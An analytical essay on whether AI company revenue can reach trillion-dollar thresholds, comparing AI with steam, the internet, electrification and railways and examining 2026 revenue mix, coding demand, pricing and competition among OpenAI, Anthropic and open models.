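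The $2 trillion threshold is 1.7% of world GDP, so AI revenue could reach it without exceeding spending on telecommunications. The $10 trillion threshold is 8.5% of world GDP, slightly more than the share of GDP that Britain spent on steam at the peak. A threshold of 10–20% of world output would require spending on AI to take a larger share of output than any of these technologies did.

One could conclude from this that AI revenue will probably level off before it reaches 10% of GDP. Conversely, one could conclude that 10% is too high a threshold, because steam transformed Britain even though spending on it stayed below that share.

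A serious weakness of the second conclusion is that none of these technologies raised growth to anything like the 20–30% a year in Cotra's definition of transformative AI. Crafts estimates that steam never added more than about 0.4 percentage points a year to British labor productivity growth. Computing and communications technology added 1.8 points in the US in the late 1990s. A few percent of GDP may be enough if "transformative" means as important as steam, but no past case shows how much revenue to expect if it means growth of 20% a year.

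### How the internet slowed

The internet is the most recent example, and the closest to AI in speed. Erdil uses worldwide internet revenue of under $1 billion in 1990, $800 billion in 2000 and under $10 trillion in 2025. From these figures he counts ten doublings in the 1990s and at most two since, after inflation, and concludes that the growth rate fell about tenfold.

He gives no source for the revenue figures, but his arithmetic is roughly right. US consumer prices rose by about 85% between 2000 and 2025, so $10 trillion in 2025 is worth about $5.4 trillion in 2000 prices, which would be 2.7 doublings. His "at most two" holds only if internet companies now earn $6 trillion (about 5% of world GDP) or less. With either number of doublings, growth since 2000 has been about a tenth as fast as in the 1990s.

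The bigger uncertainty is what the $800 billion includes. Amazon's sales in 2000 were under $3 billion, so the total must cover much more than companies that started online, perhaps including network equipment and goods that older companies sold online. If it includes goods, it overstates what people paid for the internet itself.

Estimates of spending on a technology can be very different if the technology is defined narrowly. Odlyzko calculates that at wholesale prices, carrying all the world's internet traffic would have cost less than $10 billion a year, while telecom companies were taking in $2 trillion. Similarly, a forecaster of AI revenue could count either just what people pay for access to models or everything they pay for products built on them.

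If AI followed Erdil's version of the internet's history, its revenue would triple each year until it reached 2.4% of world GDP, or $2.8 trillion, in early 2029. Growth would then fall tenfold, to about 12% a year, and revenue would reach $10 trillion around 2040 instead of 2030.

A forecaster who measured the internet's slowdown per doubling at the end of the 1990s may have had little warning of such an abrupt change. Erdil gives only an average for the decade, so we can't tell from his figures whether growth was already slowing.

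### Why electricity took forty years

A technology's effect on productivity can take decades to appear after buyers start spending on it. Economists' standard example is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David used to explain why computers seemed to have little effect in the 1970s and 1980s.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American factories ran before electricity. A steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

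Factories began using electric motors in 1883, a year after Edison first sold electric power. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later they adopted "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. Finally they adopted "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor.

Unit drive removed the need for overhead shafts, so a company could use a lighter, single-story building and arrange the machines in the order in which materials passed through them. It could also rearrange one department without shutting down the rest.

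*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Motors took about two more decades to reach half of factory power. Horsepower figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* support this timing, with motors' share rising from 5% in 1899 to 25% in 1909, 55% in 1919 and 82% in 1929.

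David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that for about three decades US manufacturing output grew less than 1 percentage point a year faster than inputs of labor and capital. Between 1919 and 1929 the gap was more than 5 points a year, and almost every industry improved. They attribute the delay in productivity gains from electrification mainly to the cost of replacing factories that still worked. Electricity also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914.

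Most of electricity's benefit to the US economy in the 1920s came from reorganizing factories, not from electricity sales. Crafts estimates that electricity added almost one percentage point a year to growth in that decade, and that about 0.7 points of this came from the reorganization. Utilities' output was only about 0.9% of GDP, so someone watching their revenue could easily have missed the change.

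The main criticism of David's account is that electricity wasn't the only cause. David and Wright point out that mass immigration from Europe ended at about the same time. Relative to prices, industrial wages rose to 50–70% above their level a decade earlier, which gave factories a strong reason to use labor better. Crafts uses an estimate that unit drive accounted for 2.4 percentage points of manufacturing's yearly productivity growth in the 1920s, or a little under half.

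Crafts also doubts that slow productivity growth in a technology's early years is much of a puzzle. A technology that accounts for a tiny part of the economy's capital can't raise total output by much, even if it works very well. This reasoning applies to AI today, when AI revenue is 0.17% of world GDP, but it would apply less if that share reached several percent.

For AI, the lag could make a revenue-based date too early. Companies might spend $2 trillion a year on AI while fitting it into their existing ways of working, as factories did when they attached electric motors to their old drive shafts. The large gains would arrive years after revenue crossed the threshold. Forty years seems too long, because an office can change how it handles documents without constructing a new building. But companies would still have to redesign jobs and procedures, and a forecast that allows no time for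 this is hard to defend.

### What railway revenue left out

Revenue can also understate a technology's benefit. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated the benefit of American railways by calculating their social saving, the extra amount that society would have had to pay to move the same goods without them:

`social saving = (cost per unit without railways − cost per unit with railways) × units moved`

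For example, if an invention lets a million people buy something for $8 instead of $10, the social saving is $2 million.

*Social savings* (Leunig, 2010) recounts Fogel's finding that the saving on freight from railways was at most 4.7% of US national output in 1890. The result surprised people who thought that railways had made the modern American economy. The saving was no larger because canal boats could already carry many goods cheaply. If horse-drawn wagons had been the only alternative, it would have been more than a third of national income. Fogel also worked out routes for 5,000 miles of extra canals that he thought would have paid for themselves if there had been no railways.

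The estimate depends heavily on the alternative form of transport assumed. Albert Fishlow's estimate was about twice Fogel's for the same country and year. Estimates for Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals, range from about 20% to 40%.

Some critics have argued that Fogel's estimate is too high, and others that it is too low. His formula assumes that people would have moved just as much freight at much higher prices, which exaggerates the benefit. Assuming instead that they would have shipped less would lower his figure for agricultural freight by 28%.

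The more important criticism is that he counted only cheaper transport and left out what it made possible. David argued that factories and shops could produce on a larger scale once they could reach distant customers, and that this might make the true benefit ten times as large. David gave no examples, but Leunig suggests the retailer Sears, whose 786-page catalog depended on shipping thousands of products to customers across the country.

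Later research supports David's side. Donaldson and Hornbeck estimate that removing all railways in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 64%, and that feasible new canals would have prevented only 13% of that loss. Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg studied manufacturing as well. According to a Becker Friedman Institute summary, they estimate that the loss without the expanded rail network would have been 25% of GDP, compared with about 3% in earlier work.

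Their figure is so much larger because they don't assume that the rest of the economy was already working efficiently. As NYU's *Spotlight* explains, if a productive firm can't borrow enough to expand, each extra unit it makes is worth more than it costs. Railways helped such firms grow, and the gain was far greater than the saving on freight. The 25% estimate is less certain than it looks because it depends on how well economists can measure such inefficiencies in nineteenth-century data.

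The capture rate depends on which estimate is used. If American railways took in 6% of GDP, as British ones did, and users gained Fogel's 4.7%, the capture rate is 6/(6 + 4.7), or 56%. With Hornbeck and Rotemberg's 25%, it is 19%. If AI companies earned $2 trillion a year, a capture rate of 56% would imply that AI was creating value worth about 3% of world GDP, and a rate of 19% would imply almost 9%.

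### Could AI be paid out of wages?

The strongest reason to expect spending on AI to surpass spending on earlier technologies is that AI could replace workers instead of equipping them. Railways competed for what people spent on transport, and electric motors for what factories spent on power. AI could compete for wages, which make up more than half of US GDP. Erdil's $20 trillion threshold, which is based on wages, is 17% of world GDP.

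Erdil thinks AI could eventually avoid what happened to the internet. If AI automates work across the whole economy, society can reinvest the extra output in more chips, factories and research, which makes even more AI possible. But he expects revenue growth to slow first.

However, earlier technologies such as electricity saved labor too. According to Devine, American factories produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5% fewer hours of work. State-regulated utilities were lowering their prices at the time, so most of the gain went to factory owners, workers and customers rather than to electricity companies.

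Steam followed a similar pattern. Between 1830 and the early twentieth century, the horsepower of Britain's stationary steam engines rose about 60-fold, while the yearly cost per horsepower fell by 80%, so spending rose only about 12-fold.

AI companies would have to avoid such a steep fall in price for their revenue to reach 10–20% of GDP. The next table shows how much of the world's paid work AI would have to do for that revenue to reach each of three shares of GDP. It assumes that wages are 60% of GDP worldwide, as in the US, and that the total amount of work stays the same.

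| Price of AI, relative to human pay | 2% of GDP | 10% of GDP | 20% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as human pay | 3% of work | 17% | 33% |
| Half | 7% | 33% | 67% |
| A quarter | 13% | 67% | more than all |
| A tenth | 33% | more than all | more than all |

If AI cost a tenth as much as people, it could do every paid job in the world and still earn only 6% of today's GDP, the same share as British railways. Revenue could be higher if cheap AI led people to buy far more work, as might happen with software or legal advice, but demand would have to grow faster than prices fell.

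AI would also have to do whole jobs, or enough of each job that employers needed fewer people. If it only makes workers more productive, employers still have to pay those workers, and AI companies can charge for only part of the improvement.

Speed is the hardest condition to meet. If revenue keeps tripling, it will reach 10% of world GDP in the spring of 2030. If AI work cost half as much as the same work done by people, AI would have to do a third of the world's paid work by then. Electric motors took twenty years to go from supplying 5% of the power in American factories to supplying 55%, and most of the workers kept their jobs.

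## What customers buy, and whether it extends beyond coding and chat

AI companies can't collect much of the world's wage bill by selling only to programmers and home chatbot users. Whether revenue can reach the higher thresholds therefore depends on what else customers buy. The companies' published figures mostly divide revenue by who pays or how they pay, so forecasters need outside estimates to break it down by type of work.

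### OpenAI's turn to business customers

In October 2025, ChatGPT subscriptions brought in about 75% of OpenAI's revenue, according to Epoch AI. Businesses now account for most of the company's revenue, up from around 30%, Perez reports in *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*. The two splits aren't strictly comparable, because a company that buys ChatGPT for its staff is both a business customer and a ChatGPT subscriber.

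Brockman also said that OpenAI's run rate grew 70% in the third quarter of 2026 while business revenue doubled. If so, the business share rose by a factor of 2/1.7, or about 1.2, and must have started the quarter above 42% to end it above 50%. The 30% figure must be from an earlier date, and the shift toward business revenue must have begun before the summer.

Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* reports that Brockman attributes the takeoff to coding agents, which had attracted little attention until the third quarter. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew from about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026 to 5 million in June, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026), and Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) gives 20 million for August. But OpenAI merged Codex into ChatGPT during this period,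 and the later counts seem to include ChatGPT Work, its agent for general office tasks. OpenAI's revenue run rate only about doubled over the same months, so most of the new users must pay little or nothing extra.

Advertising is still a tiny share of revenue. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and reached an ad revenue run rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. That was about 2.5% of its total run rate. Digiday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads business hits $1 billion run rate* estimates that OpenAI had booked about $330 million from ads by then, because monthly sales had started from zero.

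PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told investors to expect $100 billion a year from ads by the end of the decade. Ad revenue would have to grow 3.2x a year for four years to reach that level, which would be 5% of the $2 trillion threshold. OpenAI also tried to earn money from consumers through Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside a chat, but shelved it six months after its September 2025 launch.

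Subscription revenue also has a ceiling. Epoch AI calculated that $50 billion a year would take 210 million ChatGPT Plus subscriptions, at about $240 each. If all of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users paid that much, OpenAI would earn $240 billion a year. This ceiling is very generous, because the vast majority use the free tier or Go, both of which carry ads. Many also have no obvious reason to spend more, since OpenAI-backed research found that over 70% of ChatGPT queries were unrelated to work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans*.

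### What Anthropic's customers pay for

Anthropic has relied on businesses from the start. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that customers who pay by usage supplied about $3.8 billion of its 2025 revenue, or 83%, and subscriptions supplied $789 million. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* described a plan with a similar mix, in which businesses and developers would supply over 80% of revenue in 2028. But the plan projected only about $15 billion of revenue for 2026, and Anthropic booked $33 billion in the first nine months of that year.

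Usage-based revenue can come from a programmer running an agent, a bank searching its contracts, or a start-up selling a legal tool built on Claude, and the 83% figure doesn't show how much comes from each.

Outside revenue estimates exist for one product, Claude Code. DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) puts its run rate at about $2.5 billion in February 2026 and over $10 billion at the end of April, and cites an estimate of $14.4 billion for late July from the data firm TickerTrends. Based on these figures and the monthly totals Futurum Group lists for Anthropic, Claude Code brought in about 18% of the company's revenue in February and up to a third in April. Its share fell to 22% by the end of July, when Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion.

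Between April and July, Anthropic's run rate rose by up to $35 billion, while Claude Code's rose by only about $4 billion, so most of the growth must have come from other sales. Some of those sales were surely for coding too, because companies that make their own programming tools buy Claude by the token.

Anthropic's revenue has become less concentrated. In 2025 two customers each supplied 12% of it. In the first nine months of 2026 it took five customers to supply about 25%, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). Those five still spent an average of $1.7 billion each, and many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. About 250 customers spent at least $10 million in the year to September, and more than 1,900 spent at least $1 million. The latter group had nearly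 doubled since April, according to Asianet Newsable.

Some of this demand may also disappear because the customers are breaking Anthropic's terms of service. Mint reports that Anthropic estimates 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from such customers, who probably include other AI developers training their own models on Claude's answers. That is $1.7–2.3 billion for the first nine months. If revenue triples each year, losing all of it would delay the forecast date by less than a month.

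### What 900% retention means

Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900% means that its customers from a year ago now spend nine times as much. The figure accounts for customers who left, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains. Total revenue grew about 13-fold, so those customers now provide about 70% of it.

The average can hide large differences in how much each customer's spending grew. Suppose ten customers each spent $10 last year. Retention is 900% if all ten now spend $90, and also if nine still spend $10 and the tenth spends $810. Anthropic's figures suggest a pattern between these two. If its five largest customers were all customers a year ago, they account for more than a third of what last year's customers now spend.

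The retention figure also doesn't show whether the extra money pays for more coding or for work in other departments. Financial Express reports that in the third quarter, more than half of customers spending at least $100,000 a year used both the Claude Platform, which lets developers build Claude into their own software, and at least one of Anthropic's applications. The share had been around 30% three quarters earlier. Customers are buying a wider range of products, but Claude Code is one of those applications, so a customer could use both entirely within its engineering department.

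### A ceiling for coding

If employers spent a fixed share of programmers' pay on AI, coding revenue would be:

coding revenue = number of developers × average pay × share of pay spent on AI

The main sourced input is FutureSearch's estimate that American software engineers earn $229 billion a year in total. In Erdil's figures for remotable work, the world total is about 2.7 times the American one, and applying that ratio to programmers would put their pay worldwide at about $600 billion. Scaling by GDP instead, with the US at a quarter of world output, gives about $900 billion. The high case in the table doubles that to include analysts, testers and others who write code as part of their job. The numbers of developers and their average pay are round assumptions that produce these totals, and the shares of pay are also assumed.

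| Case | Developers | Average pay | Total pay | Share spent on AI | Coding revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 million | $30,000 | $600 billion | 10% | $60 billion |
| Middle | 30 million | $30,000 | $900 billion | 30% | $270 billion |
| High | 45 million | $40,000 | $1.8 trillion | 100% | $1.8 trillion |

Employers could plausibly spend 30% of programmers' pay on AI if it makes programmers 50% more productive, because the extra work would be worth 50% of their pay. Spending 100% would mean either that AI had replaced every programmer and cost as much as they did, or that employers paid as much for AI as for the programmers using it. Even then, coding alone would bring in slightly less than $2 trillion.

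Current coding revenue is uncertain. Claude Code's $15 billion in August is a safe minimum. A higher estimate uses Ramp's finding that engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending it can classify by department. Anthropic and OpenAI together earn at least $106 billion a year from businesses, if all of Anthropic's $81 billion and half of OpenAI's $50 billion come from businesses. Applying the 72% gives about $76 billion for coding. This is probably too high, because technology companies are overrepresented among Ramp's customers.

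On the higher estimate, coding revenue has already passed the low case. Reaching the middle case would take about 3.6-fold growth, or 14 months if revenue tripled each year. Starting from $15 billion, it would take a little over two and a half years at that rate. So coding could sustain the current pace of growth for another year or two, but probably not until 2030. Another year of 900% retention would raise Anthropic's run rate from $81 billion to $729 billion without any new customers, which is 2.7 times the middle case for the whole industry. Retention therefore has to fall a long way unless Anthropic's customers find large uses for Claude outside programming.

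The generous ceiling for ChatGPT subscriptions and the middle case for coding add up to $510 billion, about a quarter of $2 trillion. Under these assumptions, the remaining $1.5 trillion would have to come from other kinds of work, rival chatbots, or advertising.

The weakest assumption is that the world will want the same amount of software. When code costs much less to produce, businesses may order programs that nobody would have paid for before, and total spending on software could rise well above what programmers earn today. Falling prices reduce spending, however, and in October they offset nearly all of the growth in use among Ramp's customers.

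### Evidence from other kinds of work

People outside engineering have started to use coding agents. Huxiu reports that about 20% of Codex users in June 2026 were not developers, which would be roughly a million people. That month OpenAI added versions of its agent for particular office roles. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, describes a paper in which OpenAI reported that agent use by non-developers had grown 137-fold. She points out that every number in the paper comes from OpenAI. The growth figure also means little without the starting level, and OpenAI's own staff are far from typical office workers.

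Large companies are starting to use agents in research, security, sales and customer service, according to *The Visible Alpha AI Monitor H1 2026 update* (Otto, 2026). Otto considers the effect on productivity an open question and thinks the main difficulty is producing accurate, specialized work at low cost. OpenAI recently signed JPMorgan Chase as a partner, but the deal includes access to models for cybersecurity, so it is only partly evidence that AI is doing bankers' work.

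The best survey evidence is mixed. The consultancy McKinsey found in August 2026 that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of all respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. A company can be scaling up agents in its software department alone, so the 40% doesn't prove that agents have spread to other work.

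The flat 37% is more worrying for forecasters, because if agents were already replacing large amounts of paid work in many departments, more companies should have noticed it in their profits. But companies may need time to reorganize around agents, as factories did with electric motors, or early costs may be hiding the gains. Either way, buyers are increasing their budgets because they expect profits that most of them haven't yet seen, and a recession or a skeptical finance director could quickly end those increases.

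There is reasonable evidence that workers outside engineering use agents, but little evidence that their employers spend much on them. In Ramp's breakdown, all departments other than engineering together account for 28% of classified spending.

### Why programmers came first

One reason to treat coding as special is that a computer can easily check the work. DoNews notes that programmers have clear tasks, existing code and test results, which make it easier to tell whether an agent has finished the job. Suppose an agent gets a task right 60% of the time and automatic tests catch every failure. With three independent attempts, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Without a test, the user receives wrong work 40% of the time and has to read all of the work to find the errors. Real tests miss some faults, but a lawyer who asks for a contract has no equivalent test, and a bad clause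 may go unnoticed for years.

A coding agent can also find most of what it needs to know in the code, whereas a sales manager relies on phone calls, favors and half-remembered meetings. The people who build AI models are programmers themselves, so they use their own coding agents all day and can fix what annoys them. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. No AI company processes insurance claims on that scale, so faults in an insurance agent would take longer to find.

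People who think coding is only the first market reply that other work shares these advantages to some degree. Its results can often be checked, since accounts have to balance and a customer's complaint is either resolved or it isn't. Employers can also write down what their staff know if an agent using that knowledge would save enough money. Coding may have come first partly because Anthropic chose it. Daily Sabah credits the company's early focus on training models for coding with attracting businesses, and a similar effort could have the same effect in other fields.

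Code is also a way of doing other work. An agent that writes a short program to match invoices with payments is doing accounting work, even though a survey might record it as coding. Coding agents can therefore spread to other departments, which may explain why non-developers use a product designed for programmers.

The second view seems more likely for work with a clear right answer, such as bookkeeping and routine customer support. In law, management and sales, results are hard to check, which is a serious obstacle, and Huxiu adds that heavily regulated industries demand more reliability than agents now offer. Better models might remove that obstacle, but current sales provide little evidence that they have.

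### The revenue mix in late 2027

By the end of 2027, the mix of spending should help show which view is right. If the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic triples from $131 billion to about $390 billion and engineering's share of classified spending falls from 72% to 50%, spending outside engineering will have grown more than fivefold, assuming Ramp's customers are typical. That would be strong evidence that coding was only the first market. It would also make $2 trillion by 2029 or 2030 much more plausible, because the new revenue would come from occupations with far higher total wages than programming.

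If engineering's share is still around 70% and total revenue has less than doubled, coding will look like a special case. Revenue might then level off at a few hundred billion dollars a year, which would make AI a very large software industry but leave it well short of the thresholds for transformative AI.

A fall in engineering's share of AI revenue could easily mislead forecasters about growth in other departments. If competition cuts the price of coding agents and total revenue stays flat, engineering's share could fall to 50% while spending elsewhere rises only 1.8-fold. Forecasters should therefore track the dollars that other departments spend. They should exclude advertising, which would lower coding's share of AI revenue without any agent doing new work.

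## Whether better models keep enlarging the market

A ceiling on AI revenue matters less if better models keep raising it. The market for an ordinary product has a roughly fixed size. Once every household that wants a dishwasher has one, manufacturers mostly sell replacements, and a slightly better dishwasher doesn't change that. But a better AI model can do work that earlier models couldn't, so people who had no use for the old model may pay for the new one. On this argument, a forecaster who estimates the top of AI's S-curve from the current market will put it too low.

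*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) formalizes the idea. Each potential buyer has a minimum quality and pays for a model only if it meets that minimum. For example, a tourist will accept a rough translation, while a bank needs accounts with almost no errors. As quality rises, more people are willing to buy, which also lets sellers charge more. The theory allows that each gain in quality can add less demand than the last. How fast the ceiling rises therefore depends on how many buyers need a model only slightly better than today's.

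Existing customers keep finding more work for AI. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites OpenAI's finding that firms already using ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025 were generating about four times as many tokens by March 2026. But these firms pay by subscription, so OpenAI's revenue from them may not have risen fourfold.

### What sets the ceiling

If AI companies sell work that people would otherwise be paid to do, their revenue is:

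revenue = wage bill × share of tasks AI can do × share adopted × price relative to human labor

The share adopted is the fraction of those tasks that customers use AI for. If wages are 60% of GDP worldwide, as in the US, the world's wage bill is about $71 trillion a year. The illustrative values in the table give revenue of $178 billion, close to the size of today's generative AI market.

| Input | Illustrative value | Maximum | Room to grow |
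|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can do | 20% | 100% | 5x |
| Share adopted | 25% | 100% | 4x |
| Price relative to human labor | 5% | about 100% | 20x |

Full adoption of today's models would bring in $710 billion in revenue, and that maximum would double if better models doubled the share of tasks AI can do.

The price of AI relative to human labor may be the most important input. Redwood Research estimates that the best models do tasks for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this ratio hasn't risen as models have taken on longer tasks. The estimate covers tasks that the models complete only half the time, so customers also have to pay someone to find the failures. At 3%, AI that did all the world's paid work would earn only $2.1 trillion a year.

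### Epoch AI's $220 billion

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated a market of $220 billion a year, assuming that AI would raise productivity by 10% across $22 trillion of remote-compatible work and that AI companies would capture 10% of the gain. The estimate covered the next three years and assumed no improvement in AI capabilities. Epoch AI noted that the eventual market would be much larger.

The generative AI market came close to Epoch AI's $220 billion estimate in only ten months. Wider adoption can't explain this, because the estimate already applies a 10% productivity gain to every remote-compatible task, and most firms still don't use AI. If customers use AI for a quarter of remote-compatible work, the productivity gain multiplied by the capture rate must be 3.6% to produce $200 billion, instead of Epoch AI's 1%. A 36% gain with 10% capture would be enough. The true product is somewhat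 lower than 3.6%, because part of the revenue comes from people using chatbots at home.

Programming is probably where the productivity gain rose most. Epoch AI's assumptions imply that customers spend 1% of the value of remote work on AI. For programming, the earlier estimates of coding revenue and programmers' pay imply that employers spend between 2% and 13% of pay. If employers spent 8% of pay on AI for all $20 trillion of remotable work, AI companies would earn $1.6 trillion a year. That would require models to become as useful to accountants and lawyers as they now are to programmers.

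The next table shows the productivity gain that each level of revenue would require across all remote-compatible work, using Epoch AI's other assumptions and two capture rates.

| Yearly revenue | Gain needed at 10% capture | Gain needed at 30% capture |
|---|---|---|
| $220 billion | 10% | 3% |
| $600 billion | 27% | 9% |
| $2 trillion | 91% | 30% |
| $10 trillion | 455% | 152% |

The share of work that people can do remotely changes slowly, so most further growth has to come from the other inputs. If the capture rate stays at 10%, tripling today's revenue would take a 27% gain across all remote work. Reaching $2 trillion would require people who work with AI to produce almost twice as much. A 455% gain would mean AI was doing most of the work itself.

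### Anthropic's $40 trillion

Anthropic's filing put the market at more than $40 trillion, the value of the work that knowledge workers did in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*. That is a third of world GDP and twice Erdil's estimate of pay for remotable work. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic counted the value of the work instead of the pay for it. If wages are 60% of that value, $40 trillion of work corresponds to $24 trillion of pay.

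Companies selling shares have a reason to give generous estimates of their market, because a huge market suggests that their revenue has plenty of room to grow. Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth 30 trillion* (2026) notes that Uber claimed an addressable market of $6 trillion in 2019. Uber's yearly revenue is still less than 1% of that. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* criticizes Uber, SpaceX and Anthropic for stretching the definition of their markets until the number no longer constrained anything. The press had expected Anthropic's figure to be $30 trillion. Hindustan Times adds that an addressable market is not a sales forecast, and that outsiders would find Anthropic's hard to verify.

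Even if the $40 trillion figure is right, it makes little difference to a forecast. Anthropic describes its near-term opportunity as making knowledge workers more productive. Applying Epoch AI's 10% gain and 10% capture rate to $40 trillion gives $400 billion a year, compared with $220 billion. If revenue triples each year, it grows from $220 billion to $400 billion in about six and a half months.

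### What happens when a better model comes out

If better models open new markets immediately, total AI use should jump when a better model is released. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) looked for such jumps on OpenRouter during 2025 and found only one, after xAI released its coding model Grok Code Fast 1. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell almost as much as use of the new model rose. Claude 4 Sonnet later replaced 3.7 in a similar way, at the same price per token.

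Many customers also didn't need the best models. On an index where the top models scored above 0.7, programmers used models averaging 0.51, while people translating text used models averaging 0.32. A better model adds little to demand for translation if customers are already satisfied with much weaker ones.

This is evidence against a market ceiling that rises quickly as models improve, but most of it predates the coding agents behind the 2026 surge. Firms also take months to build a new model into their work. The effect of a release could therefore be spread over the following year and look like part of the upward trend in token use.

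### How fast prices are falling

Prices are also some of the best evidence that customers value better models and don't just want cheaper ones. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years. If customers had been content with the same quality, the average price they paid per token would have fallen too. Instead, it stayed roughly flat in 2025 because they moved to better models.

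Estimates of how fast prices fall for a fixed quality vary widely. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the price of a given benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year, though they note that much of the progress on benchmarks has come from more expensive models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) finds that list prices per token, adjusted for quality, fell only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and didn't fall at all in the last seven months of that period. The two results are compatible because the first follows the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu's index averages over models of every quality.

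Customers want finished tasks, and some newer models use more tokens for each one. If the price per token falls 40% but a task takes 67% more tokens, the task costs the same. Epoch AI (2026) says that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest way to reach each level of performance. Zhu reported a per-task result in an earlier version of his paper but withdrew it in November because his data can't show whether the price per task rose or fell.

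That doesn't refute Epoch AI's estimate. Zhu's per-task prices cover only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI found cheapest at some level of performance, and they use token counts measured only once, in the summer of 2026. Still, the 13-fold figure is for the best deal available, and a typical customer's costs have probably fallen more slowly.

### Whether lower prices raise revenue

A price cut raises revenue only if purchases grow proportionally more than the price falls. Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage rise in purchases when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is constant, a price cut changes revenue by this factor:

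`revenue after / revenue before = (old price / new price)^(elasticity − 1)`

Suppose the price of AI halves. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 2.8 times as much and revenue rises 41%. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only 1.4 times as much and revenue falls 29%. At exactly 1, revenue stays the same.

Estimates of the elasticity for AI are close to 1, so it is unclear whether price cuts raise or lower total spending. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open model at different prices and found an elasticity of about 1.1. The elasticity for the whole market must be lower, because some of that response comes from customers switching hosts. They therefore doubt that price cuts raise total spending in the short run, but think firms may respond more over several years. Lisk (2026), who also studied OpenRouter, estimates an elasticity of 0.78 or 1.10, depending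 on the assumed size of the potential market.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, calls overall demand inelastic but also found that some very cheap models attracted many new uses. In Ramp's October figures, prices fell 21% and token use rose about 29%, which implies an elasticity of about 1.1 if nothing else changed that month. However, Peterson reports that OpenAI's token volume on the cloud platform Vercel nearly doubled between June and July 2026, while its value at list prices rose only about 15%.

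Cheaper AI alone is therefore unlikely to sustain the growth that forecasters extrapolate. Even if prices fell 13-fold every year, revenue would triple each year only if the price elasticity of demand were above 1.4. The rest of the growth has to come from customers wanting more AI at any given price, which better models are supposed to achieve.

### Competition from open models

Competition from open models limits how long developers can charge a high price for a new capability. Epoch AI has estimated that open models lag the best closed models by about four months. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 87–90% less than closed ones with the same measured intelligence.

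Suppose a new model creates a market worth $120 billion a year, and its developer earns $40 billion in the first four months. An open model then matches it and forces the price down by 90%. Even if customers triple their use, the market is now worth only $36 billion a year, so the developer needs another new capability just to maintain its earlier revenue.

So far, competition has been less intense than this. Open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80% of tokens while costing about six times as much as open ones. Those averages imply that closed models received roughly 96% of the spending. Customers may pay more because they value reliability, privacy or support, or because the benchmarks miss real differences in quality. An investor quoted by Fortune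 warns that Anthropic could still lose business if companies adopt specialized models built on cheaper open ones.

Rivals with closed models also shorten a company's lead. In thezvi's view, Claude Opus 5.5 restored Anthropic's advantage in the autumn, but perhaps only until OpenAI's next models arrived. If AI progress slowed, revenue would suffer both because fewer new tasks would become possible and because rivals would have time to catch up on the tasks models can already do.

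Investors are counting on AI companies to keep a large part of what customers spend. Peterson calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic would need combined annual revenue of $2.79 trillion after ten years to justify their spring 2026 valuations. If customers worldwide spent $5 trillion a year on AI software and services by then, the two companies would need 56% of it. With a lower discount rate and higher profit margins, they would need $733 billion, or 15%.

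### Work that stays with people

The share of tasks AI can do is also limited. Epoch AI estimates that about two-thirds of US work tasks require someone to be physically present. Robots could do some of these tasks, but the revenue might go to robot makers rather than AI companies. Peterson gives the example of Figure, a robot company that preferred to develop its own models because OpenAI's aims were too broad for its needs.

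Revenue from scientific discoveries can also go to whoever owns the laboratory. GPT-5 proposed experiments that helped the biotechnology company Ginkgo cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work, and no public terms give OpenAI a royalty.

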